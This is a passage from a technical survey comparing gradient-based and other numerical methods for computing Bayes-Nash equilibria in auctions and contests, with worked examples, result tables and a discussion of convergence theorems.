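The formula works because a small perturbation ε of the parameters changes the payoff by about g · ε, where g is the true gradient, and the average of (g · ε)ε over the noise is σ²g. Subtracting the unperturbed payoff leaves this average unchanged and reduces the estimate's variance.

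For a version small enough to do by hand, replace the network by the rule b = θv, keep the opponent at v/2, and start from θ = 0.4. For θ up to 1/2 the expected payoff is (2/3)θ(1 − θ), which is 0.1600 here. Changing θ by +0.05 and −0.05 gives payoffs of 0.1650 and 0.1517, so the fitnesses are 0.0050 and −0.0083. With σ = 0.05 and P = 2, the estimate is

(0.0050 × 0.05 + 0.0083 × 0.05) / (0.05² × 2) = 0.133

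This is the true slope, and it moves θ up towards 1/2. Averaging the slopes of individual auctions would have given −0.267.

Symmetric bidders can share one network, but the perturbed copy must play against unperturbed ones. If all copies changed together, the estimate would reward collusion, because two bidders who both bid 0 and toss a coin for the item earn 1/4 each on average, compared with 1/6 in equilibrium.

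This generality requires a lot of computation. Heidekrüger and colleagues use 64 perturbations and batches of 262,144 auctions, so one gradient estimate for one bidder takes about 17 million simulated auctions. They also train the networks to bid their full valuation before the main run, because some randomly initialised networks bid 0 everywhere and cannot recover.

The noise also introduces a bias, because the method climbs the payoff averaged over nearby parameters instead of the payoff itself. Under a monotonicity condition, and for a special type of network, Heidekrüger and colleagues prove convergence to an ε-equilibrium with ε ≤ Z(2Lσ√d + δ). Here σ is the scale of the noise, d is the number of parameters, Z bounds the slope of the expected payoff, L bounds how fast bids change with the parameters, and δ is the network's approximation error. Their experiments use σ = 1/√d, which turns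 the bound into Z(2L + δ). Even if the network fits perfectly, this bound is still 2ZL, so the theorem guarantees little about the accuracy of the actual runs.

REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, needs less computation and randomises the bids instead of the parameters. Kohring explains that it suits auctions badly because their equilibria are usually pure strategies, and the variance of the REINFORCE estimate grows without limit as the bid distribution narrows to a single bid.

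### Smoothed markets

The second remedy changes the auction so that ordinary differentiation works. Kohring, Pieroth and Bichler (2023), in *Enabling First-Order Gradient-Based Learning for Equilibrium Computation in Markets*, divide the item among the bidders. Bidder i receives the share

xᵢ = e^(bᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ e^(bⱼ/λ)

where λ is a temperature. As λ approaches 0, the highest bidder's share approaches 1. Payments need smoothing too, because in the original auction only the winner pays. Each bidder therefore pays their share of the total price p, which in a first-price auction is the highest bid, and earns (vᵢ − p)xᵢ.

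The table returns to the bidder with valuation 0.8 and bid 0.3, and sets λ = 0.01.

| Opponent's bid | Slope in the original auction | Slope in the smoothed auction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1 | −1.00 |
| 0.28 | −1 | 4.37 |
| 0.32 | 0 | 5.04 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.00 |

Smoothing leaves clear wins and clear losses essentially unchanged, but it gives near-ties a large positive slope, which accounts for the benefit of winning more often. Averaged over the opponent's bids, the smoothed slope is 0.4, the correct value. Kohring and colleagues prove that when bid functions, prices and valuation densities are Lipschitz, the average of sampled slopes is an unbiased estimate of the slope in the smoothed auction.

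The smoothed auction is still a different game, so its equilibria are biased, and the size of the bias depends on how often near-ties occur. Kohring and colleagues assume that bid functions are strictly increasing and not too flat, because a flat stretch would map many valuations to nearly the same bid. If densities and payments are also bounded, smoothing changes each expected payoff by at most Kλ for some constant K. The gain from deviating is the difference between two payoffs, so an ε-equilibrium of the smoothed auction is an (ε + 2Kλ)-equilibrium of the original.

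This bound can be much larger than the actual error. In the two-bidder example, it allows a payoff error of about 3.4λ, or 0.034. For the bidder above, the actual error is π²λ²/6, so the expected payoff is 0.2998 instead of 0.3000. The error is proportional to λ only near the top of the range. For a bidder with valuation 1 who bids 1/2, smoothing lowers the expected payoff by about 0.007, because no opponent bids higher and smoothing can only take away part of a certain win.

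Lowering the temperature λ reduces the bias but makes the estimate noisier. As λ falls, the slope at an exact tie grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ, while the share of auctions that come close to a tie shrinks roughly in proportion to λ, so the average depends on a few extreme values. Kohring and colleagues recommend lowering λ only until the bias is about as small as the sampling error of the payoffs. With their batches of 262,144 auctions, that error is about 0.0001, and they use λ = 0.01. Each step requires differentiating one batch instead of evaluating 64 perturbed ones. They tested the method on single items and on several items sold independently at the same time. Kohring describes extending it to bids on bundles as an open question.

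### Simultaneous online dual averaging

The third remedy replaces the neural network with a table. In simultaneous online dual averaging (SODA), Bichler and colleagues restrict valuations and bids to finite grids and learn the probability s(v, b) that a bidder has valuation v and bids b. Each row of the table must add up to f(v), the known probability of valuation v, but is otherwise unrestricted, so the method assumes nothing about the shape of the bid function.

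Let c(v, b) be the expected payoff of bidding b with valuation v against the opponents' current tables. In a first-price auction this is (v − b) times the probability that b wins. The bidder's expected payoff is then

Σ s(v, b) c(v, b)

summed over all entries. It is linear in the bidder's own table, and c is its exact gradient. The jump no longer causes trouble, because moving probability from one bid to the next compares two whole payoffs, including the difference in the chance of winning. Finding a best response is also easy. It is a small linear programme, whose solution puts all of each row's probability on the bid with the highest c.

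With an entropy penalty, dual averaging becomes multiplicative weights applied to each row:

s′(v, b) = f(v) · s(v, b)e^(ηc(v, b)) / Σ s(v, b″)e^(ηc(v, b″))

where the sum runs over all bids b″.

In this example, two bidders each have a valuation of 0, 1/2 or 1, each with probability 1/3, and can bid 0, 1/4 or 1/2. Nobody wins a tie, a rule Bichler and colleagues used because it worked better in their experiments. Both bidders start by choosing every bid with probability 1/3 at every valuation, so a bid of 0 never wins, 1/4 wins with probability 1/3, and 1/2 wins with probability 2/3. For valuation 1, the expected payoffs of the three bids are therefore 0, 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.250 and 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.333. With η = 4, their weights are 1, e^1 = 2.72 and e^1.33 = 3.79. Dividing these by their total of 7.51 gives the last row of the table, which lists the probability of each bid at a given valuation.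 The entries of s are a third of the table's probabilities.

| Valuation | Payoff of 0 | Payoff of 1/4 | Payoff of 1/2 | New probability of 0 | New probability of 1/4 | New probability of 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.083 | −0.333 | 0.505 | 0.362 | 0.133 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 0.083 | 0 | 0.294 | 0.411 | 0.294 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.333 | 0.133 | 0.362 | 0.505 |

The most likely bid at every valuation is already half the valuation. That bid's probability is 0.96, 0.93 and 0.97 in the three rows after ten updates, and above 0.99 in all of them after twenty. Exploitability falls from 0.111 at the start to 0.069 after one update and 0.004 after ten. Bidding exactly half is an equilibrium of this small game, and it remains one if a coin toss decides ties.

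Bichler and colleagues also tried other updates that use the same gradient:

- **Euclidean dual averaging** swaps the entropy penalty for the squared-length one, so it projects the running total of past gradients.
- **Euclidean mirror ascent** is ordinary projected gradient ascent. In the example, a step of η = 0.3 changes the probabilities at valuation 1 to 0.158, 0.383 and 0.458.
- **Frank–Wolfe** mixes the current table with a best response to the opponents' current tables: s′ = (1 − η)s + η·br, with η = 2/(1 + t) at step t. Because it mixes two permitted tables, it needs no projection.

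The first Frank–Wolfe step has η = 1, so in the example it reaches the equilibrium immediately. This is a coincidence of the grid, on which uniformly random bids have the same distribution as equilibrium bids. With two bidders, setting η = 1/(1 + t) would make the rule fictitious play, so Frank–Wolfe can be thought of as fictitious play that gives more weight to recent best responses.

The table's weakness is that computing a gradient generally means summing on the order of K · Lⁿ terms, where K is the number of valuations, L the number of bids and n the number of bidders. A first-price auction with symmetric bidders and independent valuations avoids this exponential growth in n, because c depends only on the distribution of the highest rival bid.

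### From the grid back to the auction

A solution on a grid is useful only if it is nearly a solution of the original auction. To use a table there, a bidder rounds their valuation to its grid point and draws a bid from that row. Let δᵥ be the largest distance that rounding moves a valuation, and δ_b the same for a bid. Bichler and colleagues prove that an ε-equilibrium on the grid becomes an equilibrium of the continuous auction up to an error of

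ε + C(δᵥ + δ_b)

for a constant C that does not depend on the grid. Halving the spacing therefore halves the bound on the added error.

The proof has two parts. First, carrying a table over to the continuous auction barely changes anyone's payoff, because valuations move by at most δᵥ. Second, a bidder loses little by rounding their best continuous deviation to the grid. Rounding could turn a win into a loss, so the proof rounds a bid up when winning at that price is worthwhile and down when it is not. The rounded deviation is a grid strategy, so it can gain at most ε on the grid.

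The theorem covers auctions of a single object in which only a highest bid can win, including first-price and second-price auctions and their all-pay versions, where losers pay too. Bidders may differ, and their valuations may be correlated if the joint density is smooth enough. Payments and utilities must be Lipschitz. This excludes the standard model of risk aversion, in which utility is profit raised to a power below 1, because its slope is infinite at zero profit. The theorem also doesn't cover auctions of several objects or Tullock contests, in which higher effort only raises the chance of winning. SODA can still run on all of these games, but without this guarantee.

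For a risk-neutral bidder in a first-price auction, the constants in the proof limit the added error to at most 4δ_b + 3δᵥ. With 64 evenly spaced points between 0 and 1 for both valuations and bids, this bound is 0.087, more than half of the equilibrium payoff of 1/6. Guaranteeing an added error of at most 0.001 would take about 5,500 points. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing that finer grids help than for certifying a particular grid. The measured errors are far smaller than the bound.

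It also concerns payoffs rather than bids, and a grid can change which equilibria exist. If valuations and bids can only be 0, 1/2 or 1 and nobody wins ties, a bidder with valuation 1/2 earns nothing by bidding either 0 or 1/2, and each choice is part of a different equilibrium. Bichler and colleagues find the same two equilibria on finer grids, where bidders bid half their valuation, rounded up in one equilibrium and down in the other. Bürgermeister and colleagues point out that under random tie-breaking, the grid can eliminate the unique pure symmetric equilibrium, so that learners approach a set of mixed strategies instead of a single bid function.

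### What a converged table certifies

If SODA's tables converge, their limit is an equilibrium on the grid. Bichler and colleagues derive this from Mertikopoulos and Zhou's theorem that, when payoffs are concave, dual averaging can converge only to equilibria. The theorem applies because SODA's payoffs are linear and therefore concave. The result also covers tables that randomise over bids, although Bichler and colleagues describe it as convergence to a pure strategy, because a whole table counts as one action in the game they construct.

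The formal result also requires the squared step sizes to have a finite sum. The paper's dual averaging runs do not meet this condition, because their steps shrink like t^(−0.5) or more slowly. But SODA's gradients are exact, so the step sizes only need to add up to infinity, which makes a better bid's accumulated advantage grow without limit.

A finite run cannot prove that a sequence converges, so in practice it is more useful to check how much a bidder could gain by switching to a best response. SODA stops when no bidder could raise their expected payoff on the grid by more than 0.01%, or after 1,000 steps. In the first case, the bound gives a value of ε for the discretisation theorem, whether or not the tables would have converged. The check takes much more computation for neural bid functions. To estimate the largest possible gain in a single-item auction, Kohring and colleagues tried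 1,024 alternative bids at each of 1,024 valuations against about a million draws of the opponents' valuations, or more than a trillion simulated auctions.

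## Auctions and contests: gradient methods compared with other solvers

Economists could compute some auction equilibria long before anyone tried gradient methods. Most of their solvers start from the condition that no small change in a bid raises the bidder's expected payoff, and solve the equations that follow from it. A more recent kind of solver computes best responses directly, without these equations.

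### Closed forms and differential equations

Take a first-price auction with n symmetric bidders and independent valuations, and suppose everyone bids according to an increasing function b(v). Let F(z) be the probability that a rival's valuation is below z. A bidder with valuation v who bids as if it were z wins with probability F(z)ⁿ⁻¹ and earns (v − b(z))F(z)ⁿ⁻¹ on average. In equilibrium z = v must be the best choice, so the derivative with respect to z is zero there, which gives

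d/dv [b(v)F(v)ⁿ⁻¹] = v · d/dv [F(v)ⁿ⁻¹]

Integrating both sides produces a formula for b. For uniform valuations it is the familiar (n − 1)v/n.

The formula fails as soon as bidders differ. With two bidders whose valuations follow different distributions, write vᵢ(b) for the valuation at which bidder i bids b. Bidder 1 wins with probability F₂(v₂(b)), so bidder 1's best bid satisfies

v₂′(b) = F₂(v₂) / [f₂(v₂)(v₁ − b)]

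where f₂ is the density of bidder 2's valuation. Swapping the two bidders gives a second equation. If valuations start at zero, the right-hand side is 0/0 at the lowest bid, so a solver cannot simply start there. At the top, both bidders have the same highest bid, but nobody knows it in advance.

Backward shooting, the standard approach to asymmetric first-price auctions, guesses the highest bid, integrates the equilibrium's differential equations down to zero, and adjusts the guess until the solution satisfies the boundary condition there. *Numerical simulations of asymmetric first-price auctions* (Fibich and Gavish, 2011) showed that the method is inherently unstable, that changing the numerical scheme cannot fix this, and that the instability worsens as the number of players grows.

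The symmetric uniform auction gives a feel for the problem. The general solution of its equation is

b(v) = (n − 1)v/n + C/vⁿ⁻¹

where C is the error in the guessed highest bid. With two bidders, the error doubles each time v halves. With ten, it grows 512-fold. If two bidders' highest bid is 0.5 and the solver guesses 0.5001, the computed curve stops falling at a valuation of about 0.014 and never reaches zero. With ten bidders and the same error, this happens at a valuation of 0.50, so the solver loses the bottom half of the bid function.

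Fibich and Gavish replaced shooting with a boundary-value method, which imposes the conditions at both ends together. The method remained stable for any number of players, and they used it for auctions with hundreds. In *Codes for asymmetric first-price auctions*, Gavish provides versions for two and three bidders that let users increase the accuracy up to machine precision. A companion paper, *Asymmetric first-price auctions* (2012), derives a stable method that integrates upwards instead and needs no guessing when there are two types of player. *Numerical Solution of Asymmetric Auctions* avoids the differential equations by finding the points where bidders are indifferent between neighbouring bids on a finite grid, but its convergence proof assumes that the highest bid is known.

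These tools are excellent for single-object first-price auctions but do not carry over easily to other auctions. When valuations are interdependent, the equilibrium conditions become partial differential equations that are often intractable. For auctions of several objects, researchers have explicit solutions in only a few cases.

### Iterated best response with verification

Combinatorial auctions, in which bidders can bid on bundles of objects, need a different approach. In *Computing Bayes-Nash Equilibria in Combinatorial Auctions with Verification*, Bosshard, Bünz and colleagues (2020) built a solver that repeatedly moves each bidder's strategy part of the way towards a best response. It stores a bid function as bids at a set of control points, joined by straight lines. At each control point it searches for the best bid, estimating expected payoffs from random draws of the rivals' valuations.

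A separate verification phase then measures how much bidders could gain by deviating. Bosshard and colleagues added it because of what they call the false precision problem. For example, a solver that allows only bids of zero will immediately report an exact equilibrium, since no permitted deviation helps. The verification phase therefore considers all bids and valuations, including those between the control points. It gives a proven upper bound on the gain if valuations are independent and some mild conditions hold, and an estimate otherwise.

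Bosshard and colleagues' main test was the local-local-global auction, in which two local bidders each want one of two objects and a global bidder wants both. The local bidders win if their bids add up to more than the global bidder's, and they must then together pay at least what the global bidder offered. Each would like the other to pay most of it, so both bid too little. The test used 16 versions of the auction with known equilibria, each run 50 times. A run counted as solved once no bidder could gain more than 0.00001 at any valuation by changing its bid.

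The simplest version of the solver, with 160 control points and 200,000 random draws, did not meet the convergence criterion. The criterion depends on the worst valuation, so a bad estimate at one control point is enough to prevent convergence, and adding control points can reduce accuracy. Spreading the draws more evenly made the solver converge, in 950 seconds on average. Using the same draws to compare all candidate bids cut this to 27 seconds, and further improvements cut it to 4.7 seconds on a single processor thread. These times exclude verification.

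### Grid methods on auctions with known equilibria

Bichler and colleagues ran the most extensive tests of gradient methods on auctions, comparing the grid methods from the previous section with neural pseudogradient ascent and fictitious play. They used 64 grid points each for valuations, signals and bids, except where computer memory was too limited, and the stopping rule described earlier (a possible gain below 0.01% on the grid, or 1,000 steps). They averaged ten runs from random starting strategies and checked each resulting strategy on about 4.2 million simulated draws from the original, continuous auction.

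In the first auction, three bidders compete for an object that is worth the same to all of them, such as an oil field. Its value is uniform between 0 and 1. Each bidder sees only a signal o, drawn uniformly between zero and twice the value, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. In equilibrium, each bidder bids 2o/(2 + o), which is the object's expected value if the highest rival signal is also o.

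The second auction is a first-price auction with two bidders. Their signals are correlated, the object is worth the average of the two signals to both bidders, and in equilibrium each bids two-thirds of their own signal.

In the third, a buyer either awards a contract to one of two suppliers or splits it equally between them. Each supplier names one price for the whole contract and another for half of it. The results below are for uniformly distributed costs.

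| Method | Common value: time | Common value: bid error | Correlated signals: time | Correlated signals: bid error | Split award: time | Split award: payoff loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy dual averaging | 10–13 min | 0.034 | 15–16 s | 0.014 | 2 min | 0.009 |
| Euclidean dual averaging | 14–16 min | 0.019 | 11–12 s | 0.012 | 2–3 min | 0.009 |
| Projected gradient ascent | 7–9 s | 0.018 | 11 s | 0.014 | 7–9 min | 0.029 |
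| Frank–Wolfe | 2–14 min | 0.196 | 11 s | 0.020 | 7–8 min | 0.191 |
| Fictitious play | 9–14 min | 0.439 | 12–13 s | 0.025 | 7–8 min | 0.177 |
| Neural pseudogradient ascent | 15 min | 0.009 | 15 min | 0.018 | about 15 min | 0.019 |

As before, bid errors are root-mean-square distances from the equilibrium bids, and payoff losses are measured against equilibrium opponents. Payoff losses are given here as a fraction of the equilibrium payoff.

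No method is best in all three auctions. Projected gradient ascent is by far the fastest in the common-value auction, but in the split-award auction it takes longer than dual averaging and its payoff loss is three times as large. Frank–Wolfe and fictitious play have large bid errors in the common-value auction, but these occur at low signals and barely reduce bidders' payoffs. In the split-award auction, bidders using these two methods lose almost a fifth of the equilibrium payoff.

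Much of the grid methods' remaining error comes from the grid itself. In the auction with correlated signals, rounding signals and bids to 64 points would by itself cause a bid error of about 0.009, and the best grid result has an error of 0.012. The neural method does not have this rounding error, and in the common-value auction its error is half that of the best grid method.

The running times are only a rough guide, because the grid methods ran on a laptop and the neural method on graphics processors. The neural method's 15 minutes were also the length of the training run, not the time it took to reach the reported accuracy. The times do not include finding a good step size. For projected gradient ascent, Bichler and colleagues used initial step sizes from 0.01 in the split-award auction to 100 in contests. Anyone applying the method to a new auction would have to search for a suitable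 value, whereas Frank–Wolfe and fictitious play need no such search.

Bichler and colleagues also ran the split-award auction with costs drawn from a truncated normal distribution. Three of the grid methods appeared to earn 6% to 9% more than the equilibrium strategy, which should be impossible because the equilibrium strategy is by definition a best response to equilibrium opponents. Bichler and colleagues attribute the extra payoff to bids slightly above the equilibrium ones, but no bids should earn more than a best response. The reference strategy was probably not an exact equilibrium of the auction they simulated, so I would put little weight on the accuracy figures for this version.

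### The closest thing to a direct comparison

Bichler and colleagues also tested the local-local-global auction with three payment rules. All three set payments so that no group of bidders could offer the seller a better deal, but they divide the bill differently between the local bidders. Of the payments that meet this condition, the nearest-zero rule uses those closest to zero, nearest-bid those closest to the bids, and nearest-VCG those closest to the payments of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, a generalisation of the second-price auction. The table shows bid errors when the two local bidders have identical valuations half the time and independent ones otherwise.

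| Payment rule | Four gradient methods on the grid | Fictitious play | Neural pseudogradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-zero | 0.019–0.024 | 0.023 | 0.011 |
| Nearest-VCG | 0.014–0.017 | 0.018 | 0.016 |
| Nearest-bid | 0.008–0.015 | 0.015 | 0.021 |

Payoff losses were at most about 0.1% for every method. Projected gradient ascent and Frank–Wolfe finished within two seconds and entropy dual averaging within 34 seconds, while the neural method took 15 minutes. Fictitious play was the only grid method that did not meet the stopping criterion within 1,000 steps.

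Two of these auctions, nearest-VCG and nearest-bid with uniform valuations, are among the 16 that Bosshard and colleagues solved. But Bichler and colleagues did not run the best-response solver, and the two papers' results are measured differently. Bosshard and colleagues report the time until no bidder can gain more than 0.00001 at any valuation, averaged over all 16 auctions. Bichler and colleagues report an average payoff loss, rounded to three decimals, and stop their algorithm when the possible gain on the grid falls below 0.01% of the payoff.

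Even so, the best-response solver looks stronger on this auction. It met a stricter criterion on the continuous auction in a few seconds on one thread, while the grid methods took a similar time to reach a cruder answer. The grid methods are simpler, though, since they need none of the sampling techniques that made the best-response solver fast. One of these, which avoids wasting draws on auctions the bidder loses, needs a separate implementation for each type of auction.

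I know of no comparison between gradient methods and differential-equation solvers on the same auctions. Bichler and colleagues did not include one, and neither did Kohring and colleagues in their tests of smoothed markets. For a single-object first-price auction with two different bidders, the differential-equation approach would probably be more accurate, because a boundary-value solver can reach machine precision, while a gradient method on a 64-point grid leaves bid errors of around 0.01.

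### Risk aversion and Tullock contests

Gradient methods are more useful when the rules or preferences change, because only the payoff function has to be changed. Bichler and colleagues tested a first-price auction with two risk-averse bidders, whose utility is their profit raised to a power ρ below 1. With uniform valuations the equilibrium bid is v/(1 + ρ), so bidders bid more the more risk-averse they are. All four gradient methods on the grid came within 0.007 to 0.009 of this equilibrium in less than a second.

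They then applied the same approach to the all-pay auction, in which losers pay their bids too. No explicit formula is available for the equilibrium with risk-averse bidders, but earlier theory predicts that they bid less than risk-neutral bidders at low valuations and more at high ones. The computed strategies matched this prediction. Under these strategies, risk aversion also raised the seller's revenue, an effect the theory had left open.

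In a Tullock contest, a player who values the prize at vᵢ and spends effort bᵢ has an expected payoff of

vᵢ · bᵢʳ / Σⱼ bⱼʳ − bᵢ

where r determines how strongly effort affects the chances. When valuations are private, no formula for the equilibrium is known even for symmetric players with r = 1. Earlier researchers had approximated it for r = 0.5 and r = 1 by iterating best responses on a discretised version of the first-order condition.

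Bichler and colleagues computed strategies for r = 0.5, 1 and 1.5, both for two symmetric players and for a weak player with valuations between 0 and 1 against a strong one with valuations between 1 and 2. Every method met the 0.01% criterion on the grid, in under 0.1 seconds for the symmetric players and under 2 seconds for the asymmetric pair. These speeds are the most impressive in the paper, but the result has the least independent support. There is no known equilibrium to compare the strategies with, the discretisation theorem does not cover Tullock contests, and they did not run the earlier best-response method. For r = 1.5, it is not known whether the continuous contest has a pure-strategy equilibrium.

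### Several objects sold at once

Kohring and colleagues compared their smoothed-market gradient with neural pseudogradient ascent and REINFORCE in up to eight simultaneous single-object auctions. An object's value doesn't depend on which others a bidder wins, so in equilibrium each bidder uses the single-object strategy in every auction. This makes accuracy easy to check. The table gives bid errors under the first-price rule after 2,000 training steps.

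| Objects | Smoothed market | Neural pseudogradient ascent | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.011 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.013 | 0.041 |
| 4 | 0.015 | 0.028 | 0.064 |
| 8 | 0.036 | 0.104 | 0.187 |

A step took about 0.01 seconds with the smoothed market or REINFORCE and 0.15 to 0.21 seconds with neural pseudogradient ascent, so a full run took roughly 20 seconds instead of five minutes or more. Smoothing was also more accurate than neural pseudogradient ascent, the older method. All three methods lost accuracy as the number of objects grew, even though the problem consisted of several copies of the same auction. With eight objects, a bidder with the least favourable valuations could gain an estimated 0.034 against the smoothed-market strategies and 0.33 against those from REINFORCE.

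### Auctions and contests with several stages

Many sales and contests take place in stages, and what players learn in one stage affects how they act in the next. In *Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests*, Pieroth, Kohring and Bichler (2023) trained neural networks on such games with REINFORCE and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can change a strategy.

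Pieroth and colleagues studied sequential auctions in which the seller offers identical objects one at a time and each bidder wants only one. With three bidders, two objects and a first-price rule, the equilibrium is to bid a third of one's valuation in the first stage and half in the second. Bidders bid less in the first stage because they have another chance later. The experiments covered one, two and four stages, with one more bidder than objects. After 10,000 training steps, the average bid error was about 0.005 for PPO in all three cases and between 0.006 and 0.011 for REINFORCE.

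REINFORCE's figure of 0.006 in the single-stage auction is much better than the 0.021 that Kohring and colleagues measured. The longer training may explain some of the gap.

Another experiment used a four-player elimination contest. Two pairs first compete in an all-pay auction, and the winners meet in a Tullock contest for the prize. PPO's bid errors were about 0.003 in the first stage and 0.001 in the final. There is no known solution when two of the players have higher valuations on average than the others. In that case, the weaker players learned to bid nothing at low valuations and to outbid the stronger ones at high valuations.

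Cases like this one need a separate check, for which Pieroth and colleagues built a verifier. It divides each player's information and actions into 64 steps and searches that grid for the best strategy against simulated opponents. In the contest with unequal players, it estimated that a player could gain 0.003 to 0.008 by switching strategies. The largest estimate in any of their contests was 0.033, for REINFORCE in a version with correlated valuations.

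These estimates are not guarantees, because the theorem behind the verifier assumes continuous payoffs, and payoffs are discontinuous whenever the highest bid wins outright. Some estimates are negative, which means that the learned strategy did better than every strategy on the verifier's grid, so the verifier may also miss small gains from switching strategy. Checking time also rises steeply with the number of stages, from about two minutes for a two-stage game to about five hours for a four-stage game on one graphics processor.

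*Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Sequential Auctions with Verification* (Thoma, Bosshard and Seuken, 2025) introduces a specialised solver for sequential auctions. The solver discretises the auction, tracks what bidders publicly believe about one another, and solves the discretised auction by dynamic programming. It has a proven upper bound on the payoff bidders lose, and it aims at a stricter kind of equilibrium, in which strategies must remain sensible after every history of play. Pieroth and colleagues looked only for Nash equilibria, which can rest on threats a player would not want to carry out. Their earlier experiments compared the learned strategies with known formulas, so we cannot tell from them which approach is better on the same auction.

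### What limits the size of the problem

Memory is the main constraint on the grid methods, because the number of terms in a gradient grows exponentially with the number of bidders. In the split-award auction a bid consists of two prices, so 64 grid points for each price make 4,096 possible bids. With two bidders and 64 cost levels, the gradient would have 64 × 4,096² terms, about 1.1 billion, which take up 8.6 gigabytes at eight bytes each. Bichler and colleagues, using a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, ran into memory problems at this size and reduced the number of cost levels to 32. A third bidder would multiply the number of terms by another 4,096.

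Even when each bid was a single number, adding a third bidder increased the running time on fine grids from seconds to minutes, except with the shortcut for symmetric first-price auctions with independent valuations.

The other solvers have versions of the same difficulty. Bosshard and colleagues' solver must search for a best bid at every control point, and 160 points along one dimension become 25,600 in two. Random sampling works better with many bidders, and they report accurate equilibria for an auction with eight objects and six bidders, far larger than any in the grid experiments. Neural networks can be trained without a grid, but they need large batches of simulated auctions to estimate payoffs precisely, and checking the result still requires a grid. The growth in the number of bundles limits every method. Eight objects form 255 bundles, and a solver that considers a bid on each one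 cannot run in time polynomial in the number of objects.

### Which equilibrium a solver finds

When an auction has several equilibria, a solver usually returns only one, and which one it returns can matter a great deal to its users. The split-award auction has an equilibrium in which one supplier wins the whole contract, and a continuum of others in which both suppliers ask a high price for half. The methods Bichler and colleagues tested always approached the split equilibrium that pays suppliers the most. That outcome is efficient because splitting the work is cheaper in this model, but a buyer who relied on it alone would not see that the suppliers might compete for the whole contract instead.

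Pieroth and colleagues found that learning can reach a different equilibrium from the textbook one. They trained a separate network for each of three identical bidders in the two-stage second-price auction. Both algorithms consistently settled on an equilibrium in which two bidders bid more than the symmetric formula in the first stage and the third bids less. Each bidder earned about 0.247, close to the 0.25 of the symmetric equilibrium, and the verifier estimated that none could gain more than 0.001 by deviating. Researchers who train one shared network for all bidders, as is common in symmetric auctions, would never find this equilibrium.

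The outcome can also depend on the random seed. In a pricing game with correlated costs, where one firm sets its price before the other, the first firm's price ranged from 2.2 to 3.7 across seeds, and in each case there was little to gain from deviating. Best-response solvers could likewise reach different equilibria from different starting points, as Bosshard and colleagues note. They start theirs from truthful bidding, which they consider the most natural choice.

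## Why gradient learning works in auctions when the standard conditions fail

In the auction experiments, gradient methods usually settled close to an equilibrium, often from random starting strategies and without averaging. The main convergence theorems don't explain this, because they assume that the game is monotone or at least satisfies the Minty condition, and the first-price auction meets neither condition. The theorems therefore don't rule out bidders circling the equilibrium, as players do in matching pennies. Several proofs, most from 2026, explain part of the methods' success in other ways.

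### The gradient of a bid function

Auctions on a grid often violate monotonicity, but the grid itself might be to blame. In 2025 Bichler, Lunowa and colleagues, in *Beyond Monotonicity*, therefore studied the continuous auction, where a strategy is a whole bid function b(v) and all bidders use the same one. With two bidders and uniform valuations, the gradient of the first-price auction has one entry for each valuation:

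D(v) = (v − b(v))/b′(v) − v

A bidder who raises their bid slightly pays more in the fraction v of auctions they already win, which gives the term −v. They also overtake some rivals with slightly higher valuations, and more of them when the bid function is flatter. Each extra win is worth v − b(v). In a second-price auction, a higher bid does not change the price the winner pays, so only the term for extra wins remains.

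For bid functions, the dot product in the Minty condition becomes an integral over valuations. The second-price equilibrium is to bid one's valuation, and

∫ D(v)(b(v) − v) dv = −∫ (v − b(v))²/b′(v) dv ≤ 0

so the second-price auction satisfies the condition. Some extragradient-type methods therefore provably find its equilibrium.

In the first-price auction, the equilibrium bid at valuation v is v/2, and a bid function b with one kink is enough to break the condition. Suppose bids rise with slope 0.8 up to a valuation of 1/2 and with slope 0.2 after that. A bidder with valuation 0.75 then bids 0.45, which is above the equilibrium bid of 0.375. But the bid function is so flat there that bidding 0.01 more overtakes all rivals in a range of valuations 0.05 wide. This gains 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015 and costs 0.01 × 0.75 = 0.0075, so the gradient pushes the bid even higher. Bids move towards equilibrium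 for valuations below 1/2 and away from it for valuations above 1/2. The second effect is larger, so the integral of D(v)(b(v) − v/2), where D(v) is the gradient at valuation v, is positive (3/320) and the condition fails.

The same example shows that neither auction is monotone. Their gradients differ only by −v, which doesn't depend on the bid function and so cancels in the monotonicity inequality. Comparing the kinked function with v/2 gives 3/320 in both auctions, but a monotone game would give at most zero. Bichler and colleagues also ruled out two weaker forms of monotonicity. They moved the kinks to the highest valuations to show that the Minty condition fails arbitrarily close to the first-price equilibrium.

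### What convergence would certify

If learning converges, its limit is easy to identify. Setting D(v) = 0 gives the differential equation for the symmetric auction from the previous section, and v/2 is its only solution in which bids start at zero. Bichler and colleagues proved that the solution is also unique for any number of symmetric bidders with independent valuations, under mild conditions on the valuation density. So if a gradient method converges to a bid function whose slope stays above some positive number, that function is the equilibrium, and there is no need to search for profitable deviations.

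This guarantee is useful because in games without concave payoffs, a gradient method can converge to a point that is not an equilibrium. But the guarantee does not show that learning converges, and it does not cover limits with flat stretches, where the gradient may not exist.

### Measuring progress by the largest error

The Minty condition would make the squared distance to equilibrium shrink at every moment. Convergence requires only that some measure of distance shrinks. In a longer paper, Bichler, Lunowa and colleagues, in *The Convergence of Learning Algorithms in Bayesian Auction Games*, found such a measure for bid functions made of two straight pieces that meet at valuation 1/2. If the slopes are b₁ and b₂, the quantity

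10(b₁ − 1/2)² + 26(b₂ − 1/2)²

falls along every path of the gradient dynamics. In the example above, the slopes are 0.8 and 0.2 and the gradient is (0.156, 0.125), so the first slope moves away from 1/2 while the second moves towards it. The ordinary squared distance rises, but the weighted one falls because it counts the second slope more heavily. Learning also converged in experiments with up to sixteen pieces, but the proof covers only two.

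In November 2026, Bichler, Hierhager and Höhener (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Payoff-Gradient Learning in Möbius Pricing Games*, removed the restriction to straight pieces. Write y(v) = b(v) − v/2 for the error at each valuation. In continuous time, the gradient changes it at the rate

−[v·y′(v) + y(v)] / b′(v)

The term with y′ moves errors towards higher valuations, and the other term shrinks them. Where a smooth error is largest, y′ is zero, so only the other term acts and the error shrinks. If the largest error is at the top valuation, the y′ term can only help reduce it.

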